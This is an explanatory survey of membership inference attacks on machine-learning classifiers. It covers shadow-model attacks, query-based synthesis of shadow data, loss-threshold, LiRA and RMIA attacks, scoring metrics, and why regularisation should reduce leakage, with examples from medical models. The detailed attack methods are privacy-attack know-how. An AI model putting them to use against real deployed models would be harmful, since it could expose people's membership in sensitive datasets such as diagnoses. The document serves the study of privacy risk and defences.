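# Membership inference attacks and the effect of regularisation on their accuracy

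## What is a membership inference attack, and what does its accuracy measure?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record, for instance one patient's blood-test results, and submits it to the model to see whether the resulting prediction resembles those the model makes on its training data.

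Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace the idea to work by Homer and colleagues, who used published statistics about a genomics dataset to infer that a particular genome was in it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, then applied the idea to trained classifiers, inferring whether a particular record was in the training data.

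Learning that someone's data was used to train a model can reveal their diagnosis. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so an attacker who has a person's blood results and establishes that they were in that data learns the diagnosis. If the model had been trained on the general population, the same discovery might be harmless. Membership can also reveal where a person received care, as *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes.

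How serious this is depends partly on how much the attacker must already know. Knolle and colleagues tried attacks with only part of a record, and these generally worked less well. But some emergency-department patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only basic facts such as age, sex, chief complaints and vital signs. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) are more sceptical. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, they argue that unless a training set covers a whole population, the details known to the attacker may fit several people, so the person under attack can plausibly deny being the one in the data. If the set does cover everyone, membership is already known. This objection is strong when the attacker knows a few common attributes, but it seems weaker for something as individual as a chest X-ray.

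### Training, loss and overfitting

A training set is a collection of records, each usually paired with a correct answer, called a label. A classifier learns from the training set to sort new records into classes. Given a chest X-ray, it might return a 78% chance of pneumonia and a 22% chance of no pneumonia. This list of probabilities, one for each class, is called the confidence vector.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to reduce a penalty for wrong answers, the loss. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss:

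ℓ = −log(probability the model assigns to the correct class)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The training algorithm often makes tens or hundreds of passes (epochs) through the same records, each time adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on those records.

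A model overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training records that do not carry over to other records. The usual measure of overfitting is the generalisation gap, which is performance on the training data minus performance on unseen data from the same source. For example, Shokri and colleagues uploaded shopping records to Google's prediction service, which built a classifier for 100 styles of purchasing. The classifier was right on 99.9% of its training records and 65.6% of unseen ones, a gap of 34.3 percentage points. The gap can also be measured as the average loss on unseen records minus the average loss on training records. An overfitted model tends to have a lower loss on members (records in its training set) than on non-members, and the simplest attacks exploit only this difference.

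### The membership game

To compare attacks, researchers stage them as a game with fixed rules. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set out a version that runs as follows:

1. A challenger draws a training set at random from some population of records and trains the model under attack, the target model, on it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin to decide between a random record from the training set and a fresh draw from the population.
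3. The attacker receives the chosen record, with its label, and access to the target model.
4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time. Yeom and colleagues show that an attacker can beat chance only through access to the model, because the training set is itself a random draw from the population and the record alone doesn't reveal whether it was drawn from the training set or fresh from the population. A fresh draw may duplicate a training record, which keeps the highest possible accuracy slightly below 100%, but this hardly matters in a large population. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) removes the complication by requiring that the fresh record lie outside the training set.

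The guarantee fails when members and non-members come from different sources. Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, each built on a different dataset, and used the training images of one as non-members for the other. An attack in that setting may succeed partly because the two datasets differ. Knolle and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly with those from the standard game, although they expect a real attacker to face this kind of mixture.

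One of the simplest strategies, also from Yeom and colleagues, is to compute the target model's loss on the record and answer "member" if it is below the model's average training loss. Shokri and colleagues instead use shadow models, which imitate the target, to train a classifier that makes the decision.

### What the attacker can see and know

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to the target model and read its outputs, like an ordinary customer of an online prediction service. Hu and colleagues distinguish services that return the full confidence vector, those that return only the few highest probabilities, and those that return only the predicted label. Shokri and colleagues found that the attack still worked, but less accurately, when the attacker saw only the label. The share of correct guesses fell from 83% to 73% against a model that predicts a hospital patient's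 main procedure, and from 92% to 66% against a purchase classifier.

With white-box access, the attacker can also see the model's parameters and intermediate calculations. The attacker can then compute gradients, which measure how the loss on a record would change if each parameter changed slightly. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters has white-box access, but most of the published attacks that Hu and colleagues survey use only black-box access.

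Attackers may also have outside knowledge. Most studies assume that the attacker knows the data distribution, which in practice means having records from the same population that are not in the target's training set. Shokri and colleagues show that an attacker without real records can sometimes make synthetic ones from summary statistics or by querying the target. The attacker may know the model's architecture (its type and layout) and its hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training, such as the number of epochs). An attacker who knows neither can still train a model on the commercial service that produced the target.

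Some experiments give the attacker even more information. In *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020) provide the target model's average training loss and a sample of known members and non-members. A strong attacker was the sensible choice for testing defences, but their results describe one that is better informed than most real models are likely to face.

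### How researchers score an attack

Attack accuracy is the share of correct guesses on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy counts missed members and wrongly labelled non-members together, while the other common measures separate these errors. For example, Shokri and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall for the attack on the hospital model with full confidence vectors, and the other measures can be calculated from these. On 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, such an attack would label 950 members and about 284 non-members as "member".

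| Measure | Definition | Hospital model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | Correct guesses ÷ all guesses | 83% |
| Recall, or true-positive rate | Members labelled "member" ÷ all members | 95% |
| False-positive rate | Non-members labelled "member" ÷ all non-members | 28% |
| Precision | Members labelled "member" ÷ all records labelled "member" | 77% |
| Advantage | 2 × (attack accuracy − 50%) | 66–67%, depending on rounding |

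Advantage is attack accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 100%. It also equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Kaya and colleagues report that the loss-threshold attack had an advantage of 35.8% against an unregularised classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy is 50% plus half the advantage, so the attack was 67.9% accurate. The conversion matters when comparing papers, because an advantage of 35.8% is a better result for the attacker than an accuracy of 60%. *De-identification is not enough* gives an attacker advantage of 0.47 against a model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes. On the usual definition, that is an accuracy of 73.5%, even though identifying details had been removed from the hospital notes in the training set.

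Another attack, which learns its decision rule from known members and non-members, reached an advantage of only 18.5%, or an accuracy of about 59%, against the same CIFAR-10 classifier. Attack accuracy measures how well one particular attack performs, so it gives only a lower bound on the leakage.

Precision needs care for another reason. Outside the laboratory, members are rarely half of the records an attacker might test. Jebreel and colleagues therefore use a version of precision that takes into account p, the share of members among those records:

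precision = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The researchers set p at 10%, which they consider generous to the attacker. At that setting, the hospital attack's precision drops from 77% to about 27%, even though its accuracy on the balanced test set is still 83%. Nearly three in four of the people it identifies as members are therefore not members.

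Most attacks give each record a score and classify it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The attacker can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but will then miss more members. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

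Carlini and colleagues recommend looking at the end of that curve where the false-positive rate is low, such as 0.1%. The true-positive rate there is the share of members that an attack finds while wrongly flagging at most one non-member in a thousand. It can differ sharply from attack accuracy. Their loss-threshold attack on a well-trained CIFAR-10 classifier was 60% accurate but found 0% of members at that false-positive rate. Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as reliable only if its precision is at least 95%. If members make up 10% of the records and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, an attack would have to find about 17% of the members to meet that standard.

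### Regularisation and its settings

Regularisation is any change to training that aims to reduce overfitting. Developers used it to make models more accurate on new data long before anyone considered it as a defence against membership inference. Each regularisation method has a setting that controls its strength.

The L2 penalty adds a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ θᵢ²

The θᵢ are the model's parameters, and a larger coefficient λ pushes them harder towards zero. This is often called weight decay in papers on neural networks. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Early stopping ends training before the loss on the training records has fallen as far as it could, and fewer epochs mean stronger regularisation.

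A training label normally puts probability 1 on the correct class. Label smoothing spreads a little of that probability evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. Data augmentation changes the inputs rather than the labels, for example by randomly shifting and cropping each photograph every time it comes up in training.

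Distillation trains a second model on the confidence vectors of a first one. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how soft those vectors are. If zᵢ is the first model's raw score for class i, the probability for that class is

exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the usual confidence vector, and as T rises the probabilities draw closer together.

These settings have no common scale, so a λ of 0.01 cannot be called stronger or weaker than a dropout rate of 50%. Kaya and colleagues instead compare methods that reduce the model's accuracy by a similar amount. They measure this reduction as a relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy a model loses on unseen data divided by the accuracy it had without regularisation. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, which started at 81.9%, a relative drop of 5% means an accuracy of 77.8%.

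## How is a shadow-model attack built?

The target model's training set is secret, so an attacker has no known members and non-members on which to compare the model's outputs. Shokri and colleagues therefore train shadow models in the same way as the target, on data the attacker holds. Because the attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, a classifier, called the attack model, can be trained to distinguish members from non-members by the shadow models' outputs. The attacker then applies it to the target's outputs. The method assumes that when similar models are trained on similar data, their outputs differ between members and non-members in similar ways.

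### The procedure

1. The attacker obtains shadow data, which are records in the same format as the target's training data and from a similar population.
2. The attacker draws k training sets from these data, each with a held-out set of the same size, and trains one shadow model on each training set.
3. The attacker queries every shadow model on its own training set and on its held-out set, and keeps the confidence vectors.
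4. The attacker labels each vector "in" if the record was in that shadow model's training set and "out" if it was in the held-out set.
5. The attacker sorts the labelled vectors by the true class of the record and trains one attack model for each class.
6. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and gives the resulting confidence vector to the attack model for that record's class, which answers "member" or "non-member".

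An attacker who knows the target's architecture and training algorithm can use them for the shadow models. Otherwise, the attacker can train the shadow models on the same commercial service that built the target. The shadow models' training sets may overlap with one another, but Shokri and colleagues keep them all separate from the target's training set. This is the hardest case for the attacker, because any overlap with the target's set would help.

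The attacker trains a separate attack model for each class because the confidence vectors depend heavily on a record's true class, for members and non-members alike. In the purchase experiments, the attack models were either neural networks with one hidden layer of 64 units or classifiers built by Google's service. Translation models and reinforcement-learning agents produce sequences of outputs, so attacks on them need different features.

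The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the target predicts a hospital patient's main procedure, and the attacker has 4,000 records of other patients. The attacker trains five shadow models on 1,000 records each, and holds out another 1,000 for each. One patient, who had a hip replacement, is in the first shadow model's training set and the second's held-out set. The first model gives "hip replacement" a probability of 0.99 for her record, and the second gives it 0.90. The attacker labels the first model's vector of probabilities "in" and the second's "out". The five shadow models produce 10,000 labelled vectors, and 300 of them come from hip-replacement patients. From those 300, the attack model for hip replacements learns that a probability above about 0.95 usually means "in".

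The attacker now tests the record of another hip-replacement patient, whose membership is unknown. The target model assigns a probability of 0.97 to "hip replacement", 0.02 to "knee replacement" and 0.01 to everything else. The attack model estimates an 80% chance of membership and classifies the record as a member.

### Where the shadow data come from

An attacker with real records from the same population can simply use those. Shokri and colleagues also tried three substitutes.

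One way to get training data for shadow models is to synthesise records by querying the target, on the assumption that records it classifies with high confidence resemble its training data. The attacker picks a class and starts from a random record. At each step, the attacker changes some randomly chosen features, queries the target, and keeps the change if the probability of the chosen class has not fallen. After several rejected changes in a row, the attacker changes fewer features at a time to narrow the search. Once the chosen class is the most likely one and its probability exceeds a minimum, the attacker adds the record to the shadow data with a chance equal to that probability; otherwise, the search continues.

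For the purchase data, where each record lists which of 600 products a customer bought, the search began by changing 128 features at a time. It halved that number after ten consecutive failures, down to a minimum of four. Each synthetic record took 156 queries on average, so the 30,000 records needed about 4.7 million. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that this many queries might alert the provider and are expensive if the service charges per query.

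The target gave high confidence to the synthetic records in both the shadow models' training sets and their held-out sets, so the attack model has to find some difference between "in" and "out" records beyond high confidence.

The attacker can also generate synthetic training data for the shadow models from population statistics alone, choosing each feature independently according to how common each value is in the population. This ignores any relationship between features, such as which products people tend to buy together.

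The remaining substitute is a noisy version of real data. Shokri and colleagues simulated this by taking records of the places people in Bangkok had visited and replacing 10% or 20% of the features with random values. The table gives the results of all these attacks against models that Google's service built.

| Target | Shadow data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase classifier | Real records | 93.5% | 99.4% |
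| Purchase classifier | Synthetic, from population statistics | 79.5% | 99.1% |
| Purchase classifier | Synthetic, from querying the target | 89.6% | 52.6% |
| Location classifier | Real records | 67.8% | 98% |
| Location classifier | Real records with 10% noise | 66.6% | 99% |
| Location classifier | Real records with 20% noise | 61.3% | 100% |

The query-based attack was usually right when it labelled a record a member, but it missed nearly half the members. For a few classes its precision was below 10%, far worse than guessing. Each of these classes made up less than 0.6% of the target's training data, and some had fewer than 30 records out of 10,000. The target had too few training examples from these classes to classify such records confidently, so the search had little to guide it.

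Synthesis can also fail when there are too many possible inputs to search, as with high-resolution images. Salem and colleagues consider it practical only for records made up of yes-or-no features. An attacker without real data therefore has a much better chance against a model trained on a simple table of purchases than against one trained on medical scans.

### What the original attack achieved

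Shokri and colleagues trained 100 shadow models for each attack on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes, 20 for the purchase data, 10 for the hospital data and 60 for the location data. They measured precision separately for each class and reported the median. On CIFAR-10, the median fell from 78% to 71% as the target's training set grew from 2,500 to 15,000 photographs. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 100% to 97% as the training set grew from 4,600 to 29,540. Recall was close to 100% throughout.

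These were poor classifiers by later standards. Even with the largest training sets, they correctly classified only 60% of unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% of unseen CIFAR-100 photographs.

The attack's median precision against classifiers of 100 purchasing styles, each trained on 10,000 records, was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's in its default configuration. The Amazon figure rose to 84% when the service made up to 100 passes through the data instead of 10 and used a different L2 setting. The paper's introduction calls the 94% and 74% figures accuracies, but its plot of the results gives them as precision. The difference matters for the Amazon model, because an attack that finds every member with a precision of 74% has an accuracy of about 82% on a balanced test set.

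The attack failed against some targets. Its precision was 50.3% against a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and 51.7% against a classifier of handwritten digits. Shokri and colleagues also divided the purchase data into different numbers of classes, and the attack became more precise as the number rose:

| Purchase classes | Target's accuracy on unseen records | Attack precision |
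|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 65.9% | 93.5% |

Shokri and colleagues attribute the attack's higher accuracy on models with more classes to the amount of information in the output. With two classes, the second probability is one minus the first, so the attack model has only one number to use. A model with 100 classes returns far more detail and must learn finer distinctions. But as classes were added, the target model's accuracy on unseen records also fell steeply, while its accuracy on the training records stayed near 100%. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more classes from that of more overfitting.

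### Simpler attacks

Salem and colleagues tested how much of this an attacker could do without. Their first attack used a single shadow model and a single attack model for all classes. The attack model received only the three highest probabilities in each confidence vector, in descending order. On CIFAR-100, this attack had 95% precision and 95% recall, compared with 95% and 94% for the original design, which used 10 shadow models and 100 attack models. Using up to ten shadow models in the simpler attack made no significant difference on the four datasets they tried.

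However, the target was badly overfitted, with accuracy 78 percentage points lower on unseen CIFAR-100 photographs than on its training data. Even a crude attack can do well with such a large gap, so the result does not show that one shadow model is enough against a classifier that generalises better.

The shadow model did not need the target's exact settings either. With matching settings, the attack on the 100-class purchase model had 89% precision and 86% recall. Halving the shadow model's batch size (the number of records processed per training step), hidden units and regularisation parameters reduced precision to 86% and recall to 83%. Doubling these settings reduced precision to 82% and recall to 80%.

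The attack worked poorly when the shadow model was an entirely different type of classifier from the target. Salem and colleagues handled targets of unknown type by training a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on the same shadow data, then pooling their labelled outputs to train one attack model. This worked about as well as knowing the type when the target was a neural network or a logistic regression. Against a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, precision fell from 100% to 94%.

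The shadow model can even be trained on a different kind of data from the target model. A shadow model trained on newsgroup messages produced an attack on a CIFAR-100 photograph classifier with 94% precision and 93% recall. This is possible because the attack model's only input is three sorted probabilities, without their class labels. When Salem and colleagues plotted these probabilities for the two datasets, members of both clustered together, away from the non-members. The handwritten digits and the ten-class purchase data showed no such clear clusters, and the attack did not transfer well between them.

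Their last attack used no shadow model. The attacker classifies a record as a member if the highest probability in the target's confidence vector exceeds a threshold, so unlike in the loss-threshold attack, the attacker does not need the record's true class. To choose the threshold, the attacker queries the target with random inputs, such as images of random pixels, and treats them as non-members. The attack worked well on most of the datasets when the threshold was set so that only 10% of these inputs exceeded it. No fixed threshold, such as 50%, worked on all of them.

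### Adjusting the test to each record

Carlini and colleagues repeated several earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers trained with standard methods for reducing overfitting. On CIFAR-10, Shokri and colleagues' attack barely outperformed the much simpler loss-threshold attack, both in accuracy and at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Both attacks apply the same rule to records that differ greatly in difficulty. A typical photograph of a ship may have a low loss even in a model that was not trained on it, while an odd one may have a fairly high loss even in a model that was. A threshold shared by all ships will tend to label the typical photograph a member and the odd one a non-member, regardless of whether either was in the training data. Shadow models can help here if they are used differently from the original design, to measure how models behave on one particular record.

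*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) describes several attacks as the same test with different thresholds. Each attack classifies a record as a member if the target model's loss on it is below a threshold. The attacker sets the threshold so that the losses of a chosen share α of non-members will fall below it. For α = 1%, the attacker collects losses on non-members and uses the value that 1% of them fall below. The attacks differ in where these losses come from.

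| Attack | Threshold depends on | Losses used to set it |
|---|---|---|
| S | The record's class | Shadow models' losses on non-members of that class |
| P | The target model | The target's losses on other records from the population |
| R | The individual record | Losses on that record from shadow models trained without it |
| D | The record and the target | Losses on that record from models trained to copy the target, using population records that the target has relabelled |

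Ye and colleagues formalise Shokri and colleagues' method as Attack S. They report that Attack P, which needs no shadow models, matches or beats Attack S with far less computation. Attack R addresses the ship problem directly by comparing the target model only with models that were not trained on the same photograph. Attack D also tries to account for the rest of the target model's training set, which the attacker cannot see.

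Setting the threshold in advance is more realistic, because a real attacker has to choose one before finding out which guesses were right. A researcher who knows the true answers can try every threshold and report the best result.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), also considers each record separately, but it compares how likely the target's output would be if the record were a member with how likely it would be if the record were not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, thresholding the ratio of these likelihoods gives the highest possible true-positive rate for any chosen false-positive rate. The lemma assumes that the likelihoods are known exactly, whereas LiRA estimates them from shadow models.

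For a given record, the attacker trains some shadow models with it (IN models) and some without it (OUT models). The attacker takes the probability p that each model assigns to the record's correct class and converts it to

φ(p) = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

Probabilities near 1 are bunched together, and this conversion spreads them out so that they roughly follow a normal curve. The attacker calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of the converted values, separately for the IN and OUT models. If φ is the target's converted value on the same record, the score is

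Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) ÷ N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

where N is the height of the normal curve at φ. A score above 1 favours membership, although an attacker who wants few false alarms will demand a much higher one. Some later papers, such as *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026), use the logarithm of this ratio, so that positive scores favour membership.

The class-wide attack classified the invented hip-replacement record as a member, but this attack favours the opposite conclusion. The target model gave the correct class a probability of 0.97, so φ is 3.48. Suppose φ has a mean of 3.3 across the OUT models and 4.5 across the IN models, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both groups. The record is easy to classify, and models that weren't trained on it typically give the correct class a probability of about 0.96. The score is then 0.24, so the target's output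 is about four times as likely if the patient is a non-member.

Now suppose another hip-replacement patient has an unusual combination of conditions, and the target gives the correct class a probability of only 0.60, so φ is 0.41. For this patient, φ has a mean of −2 across the OUT models and 1 across the IN models, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The score is 15, which strongly favours membership, although the class-wide attack would have classified the patient as a non-member at a probability of 0.60.

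The next table compares the attacks on Carlini and colleagues' classifiers, with 256 shadow models for each attack that uses them. TPR is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 TPR | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
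| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA's advantage is modest in accuracy but very large at the low false-positive rate. To find the source of this advantage, Carlini and colleagues added the attack's parts one at a time on CIFAR-10. With a separate loss threshold for each record, midway between the IN and OUT means, the attack found 1.7% of members. Converting the probabilities raised this to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Querying the target with shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, like those it may have seen in training, raised it to 8.4%.

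The normal curves help because very low false-positive rates depend on rare outputs. An attacker who only counts how many of 256 OUT models had a lower loss cannot aim for a false-positive rate below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. A fitted curve extends beyond the observed values, but using it assumes that its shape is right.

LiRA also works when some of the attacker's assumptions about the target are wrong. It worked equally well when the shadow models' training data did not overlap with the target's. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a publicly available CIFAR-10 classifier with shadow models of a different size, the true-positive rate dropped only from 5% to 4%. Training the shadow models on photographs from a different source weakened the attack more at low false-positive rates.

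In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations have often overstated LiRA's power by attacking models that were overconfident on their training data. Carlini and colleagues' image classifiers fit this description to some extent, since they classified every training photograph correctly despite the measures against overfitting. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues still describe LiRA as widely regarded as the best black-box attack at extremely low false-positive rates.

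### The cost of shadow models

LiRA works best when the attacker trains many shadow models. Carlini and colleagues found little benefit beyond 64, but the attack deteriorated quickly with fewer, because a variance estimated from a handful of values is unreliable. Using one variance for all records helped when there were fewer than 64. A CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training 256 one after another would take about 26 hours. For a large model, the attack could require too much computation to be practical.

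The attacker can use the same shadow models for many records by training each model on a random half of the data, so that every record is in about half of the training sets. But a new record requires new IN models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes that the full version of the attack, called online LiRA, therefore takes more computation than the offline version, which uses only OUT models. Offline LiRA calculates the probability that a model trained without the record would be at least as confident as the target. This probability is 38% for the first invented patient and 0.8% for the second, so only the second looks like a member.

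Carlini and colleagues reported that the offline version lost at most a fifth of the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) ran the published code and, like two other groups, found that the offline version performed much worse than reported. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, their paper, proposes RMIA, an attack that requires less computation and compares the record with other records from the population as well as with the outputs of shadow models.

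For a record x, RMIA divides the probability that the target gives the correct class by the average probability that the shadow models give it. It does the same for a random population record z, and compares the two:

LR(x, z) = (p_target(x) ÷ p_average(x)) ÷ (p_target(z) ÷ p_average(z))

The attacker repeats this for many different z. The membership score is the fraction of these z for which LR(x, z) is at least γ, a threshold of 1 or more. If γ is 1 and the attacker answers "member" only for scores of at least 0.99, the expected false-positive rate is 1%.

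In the invented example, suppose the shadow models give the first patient's correct class an average probability of 0.98 and the second's 0.42. The target model gave 0.97 and 0.60, so the ratios are 0.99 and 1.43. If most population records have ratios near 1, the second patient's ratio will be higher than nearly all of them and the first's will not. The average should include both IN and OUT models, but the offline version of RMIA trains only OUT models and adjusts their average upwards to account for the missing IN models.

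Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance.

| Number of shadow models | Offline RMIA | Offline LiRA | Online LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.686 | 0.532 | Needs at least 2 |
| 2 | 0.701 | 0.544 | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.710 | 0.546 | 0.670 |
| 127 offline, 254 online | 0.717 | 0.552 | 0.720 |

RMIA's AUC is almost as high with one shadow model as with 127, but extra models still help at low false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, RMIA found 1.2% of members with one model and 4.2% with 127. Its lead over LiRA is clearest when the attacker has little computing power. With 254 models, online LiRA had a slightly higher AUC than online RMIA on CIFAR-100 (0.915 against 0.910).

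Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, reduce the computation needed to produce shadow models. They first tried copying each trained model and randomly deleting some of the copy's weights. These copies did little to improve LiRA. Copies with weights deleted from the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, could behave too differently from the target. Copies with weights deleted from the fully connected layers, which link every unit to every unit in the layer before, added little new information. The copies also shared the originals' training data, and the attack worked best when every shadow model had its own training set.

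SHAPOOL uses a mixture of experts, a network in which each layer contains several interchangeable parts called experts. Choosing one expert from each layer gives a complete path through the network, and each path can serve as a shadow model. Three layers of four experts, 12 in total, give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths, and training the network once trains all of them.

Paths that share experts tend to give similar outputs, so SHAPOOL assigns each training record to a fixed, random set of paths and penalises pairs of paths whose outputs are too similar. Bai and colleagues call this penalty regularisation, but it is meant to keep the shadow models different from one another rather than to reduce overfitting. SHAPOOL also adjusts paths that were trained on too little data, so that they fit their training records about as closely as an independently trained model would.

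Bai and colleagues report that SHAPOOL gives LiRA and RMIA comparable results in much less computing time when the attacker needs many shadow models, and better results when the attacker can train only a few. It does not reduce what the attacker needs to know, and in the experiments the attacker still knows the target's architecture and loss function and has data from the same distribution.

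## Why should regularisation lower attack accuracy?

Regularisation should weaken membership inference because it aims to reduce the generalisation gap, one of the differences that attacks exploit. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage of a very simple attack is proportional to that gap. The derivation here follows the expanded version of their paper, *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*.

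### From the generalisation gap to an attack

Suppose the loss on any record lies between 0 and some bound B. The attacker queries the target model, works out the loss ℓ on the record, and answers "member" with probability 1 − ℓ/B. A record with zero loss always gets the answer "member", and a record with the maximum loss never does. Averaged over many records, this gives

true-positive rate = 1 − (average loss on members ÷ B)

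false-positive rate = 1 − (average loss on non-members ÷ B)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

advantage = (average loss on non-members − average loss on members) ÷ B

The part in brackets is the generalisation gap, measured in loss. If the average loss is 0.1 on members and 0.9 on non-members, and B is 4, the advantage is 20% and the attack accuracy is 60%. A regulariser that halves the gap also halves this attack's advantage.

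The theorem covers the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a wrong one, but it does not directly cover the cross-entropy loss, which has no upper bound. With the 0–1 loss, B is 1, and the attacker answers "member" whenever the target model classifies the record correctly. The advantage equals the model's accuracy on its training records minus its accuracy on unseen records (its test accuracy).

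A similar result holds for models that predict a number. Suppose their errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ_S on members and σ_D on non-members. An attacker who knows both values can work out which group is more likely to produce a given error. The advantage then depends only on the ratio r = σ_D ÷ σ_S:

advantage = erf(rc) − erf(c), where c = √(ln r ÷ (r² − 1))

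The error function, erf, gives areas under the normal curve. The advantage is about 32% when errors are typically twice as large on non-members as on members (r = 2), and about 9% when they are 1.2 times as large. It approaches zero as r approaches 1.

### The gap attack on a real model

The location classifier that Shokri and colleagues attacked correctly classified all its training records and 66% of unseen ones. Suppose an attacker tests 100 members and 100 non-members, and calls every correctly classified record a member. The attacker will be right about all 100 members but only 34 of the non-members, which gives an attack accuracy of 134 out of 200, or 67%. Recall is 100%, and precision is 100 ÷ 166, or about 60%.

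The shadow-model attack had a precision between 60% and 80%, depending on the class. Its overall precision of 67.8% and recall of 98% imply an accuracy of about 76% and a false-positive rate of about 47%. It therefore rejected at least 19 of the 66 non-members that the target had classified correctly. The gap attack cannot reject any of these, because it uses only whether the classification was right, so the shadow-model attack must have used further information from the confidence vectors.

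Bentley, Gibney and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics*, derived the highest average accuracy an attack can achieve if the attacker knows only the model's training and test accuracy, the share of members, and whether the model classified each record correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this accuracy is (1 + g) ÷ 2, where g is the gap between training and test accuracy. A model with a gap of 20 percentage points is therefore open to an attack that is at least 60% accurate, whatever regulariser its developer used.

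Bentley and colleagues used this theory to calculate the gap attack's precision, then compared it with the precision that Shokri and colleagues had measured for the shadow-model attack. All the target models in the table came from Google's service.

| Target | Accuracy gap (percentage points) | Gap attack precision | Shadow-model attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.6 | 50.2% | 50.3% |
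| Handwritten digits | 5.6 | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| Hospital procedures | 15.1 | 56.4% | 65.7% |
| Locations | 32.7 | 59.8% | 67.8% |
| Purchases, 50 classes | 30.7 | 59.1% | 86.0% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 34.0 | 60.3% | 93.5% |

Shadow models added almost nothing when the gap between training and test accuracy was tiny. But the location model and the 100-class purchase model had nearly the same gap, and the shadow-model attack was far more precise against the purchase model. The best attack can do much better than the minimum implied by the accuracy gap.

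The minimum also depends on the share of members among the records tested. If only 10% were members, an attacker who always answered "non-member" would be 90% accurate without finding any members, and the gap attack on the location model would be less accurate than that.

### How regularisers bring the losses together

An L2 penalty discourages a model from fitting patterns that help with only a few records. Suppose a model is training on 10,000 purchase records, and one extra parameter of size 1 would cut the loss on a single unusual customer from 0.69 to 0.01. The average loss would fall by 0.68 ÷ 10,000, or 0.000068, while the penalty would rise by λ. Adding the parameter therefore lowers the total of loss and penalty only if λ is below 0.000068. If 100 customers shared the pattern, it would do so for any λ below 0.0068. Real networks spread each pattern over many parameters, so this is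 only an illustration, but it shows why a moderate penalty tends to remove what is peculiar to one record before it removes what many records share.

The penalty also limits confidence. A classifier needs large raw scores to assign a probability of 0.999, and large scores usually require large parameters. The limit reduces confidence most on members, because the unregularised model was most confident about them.

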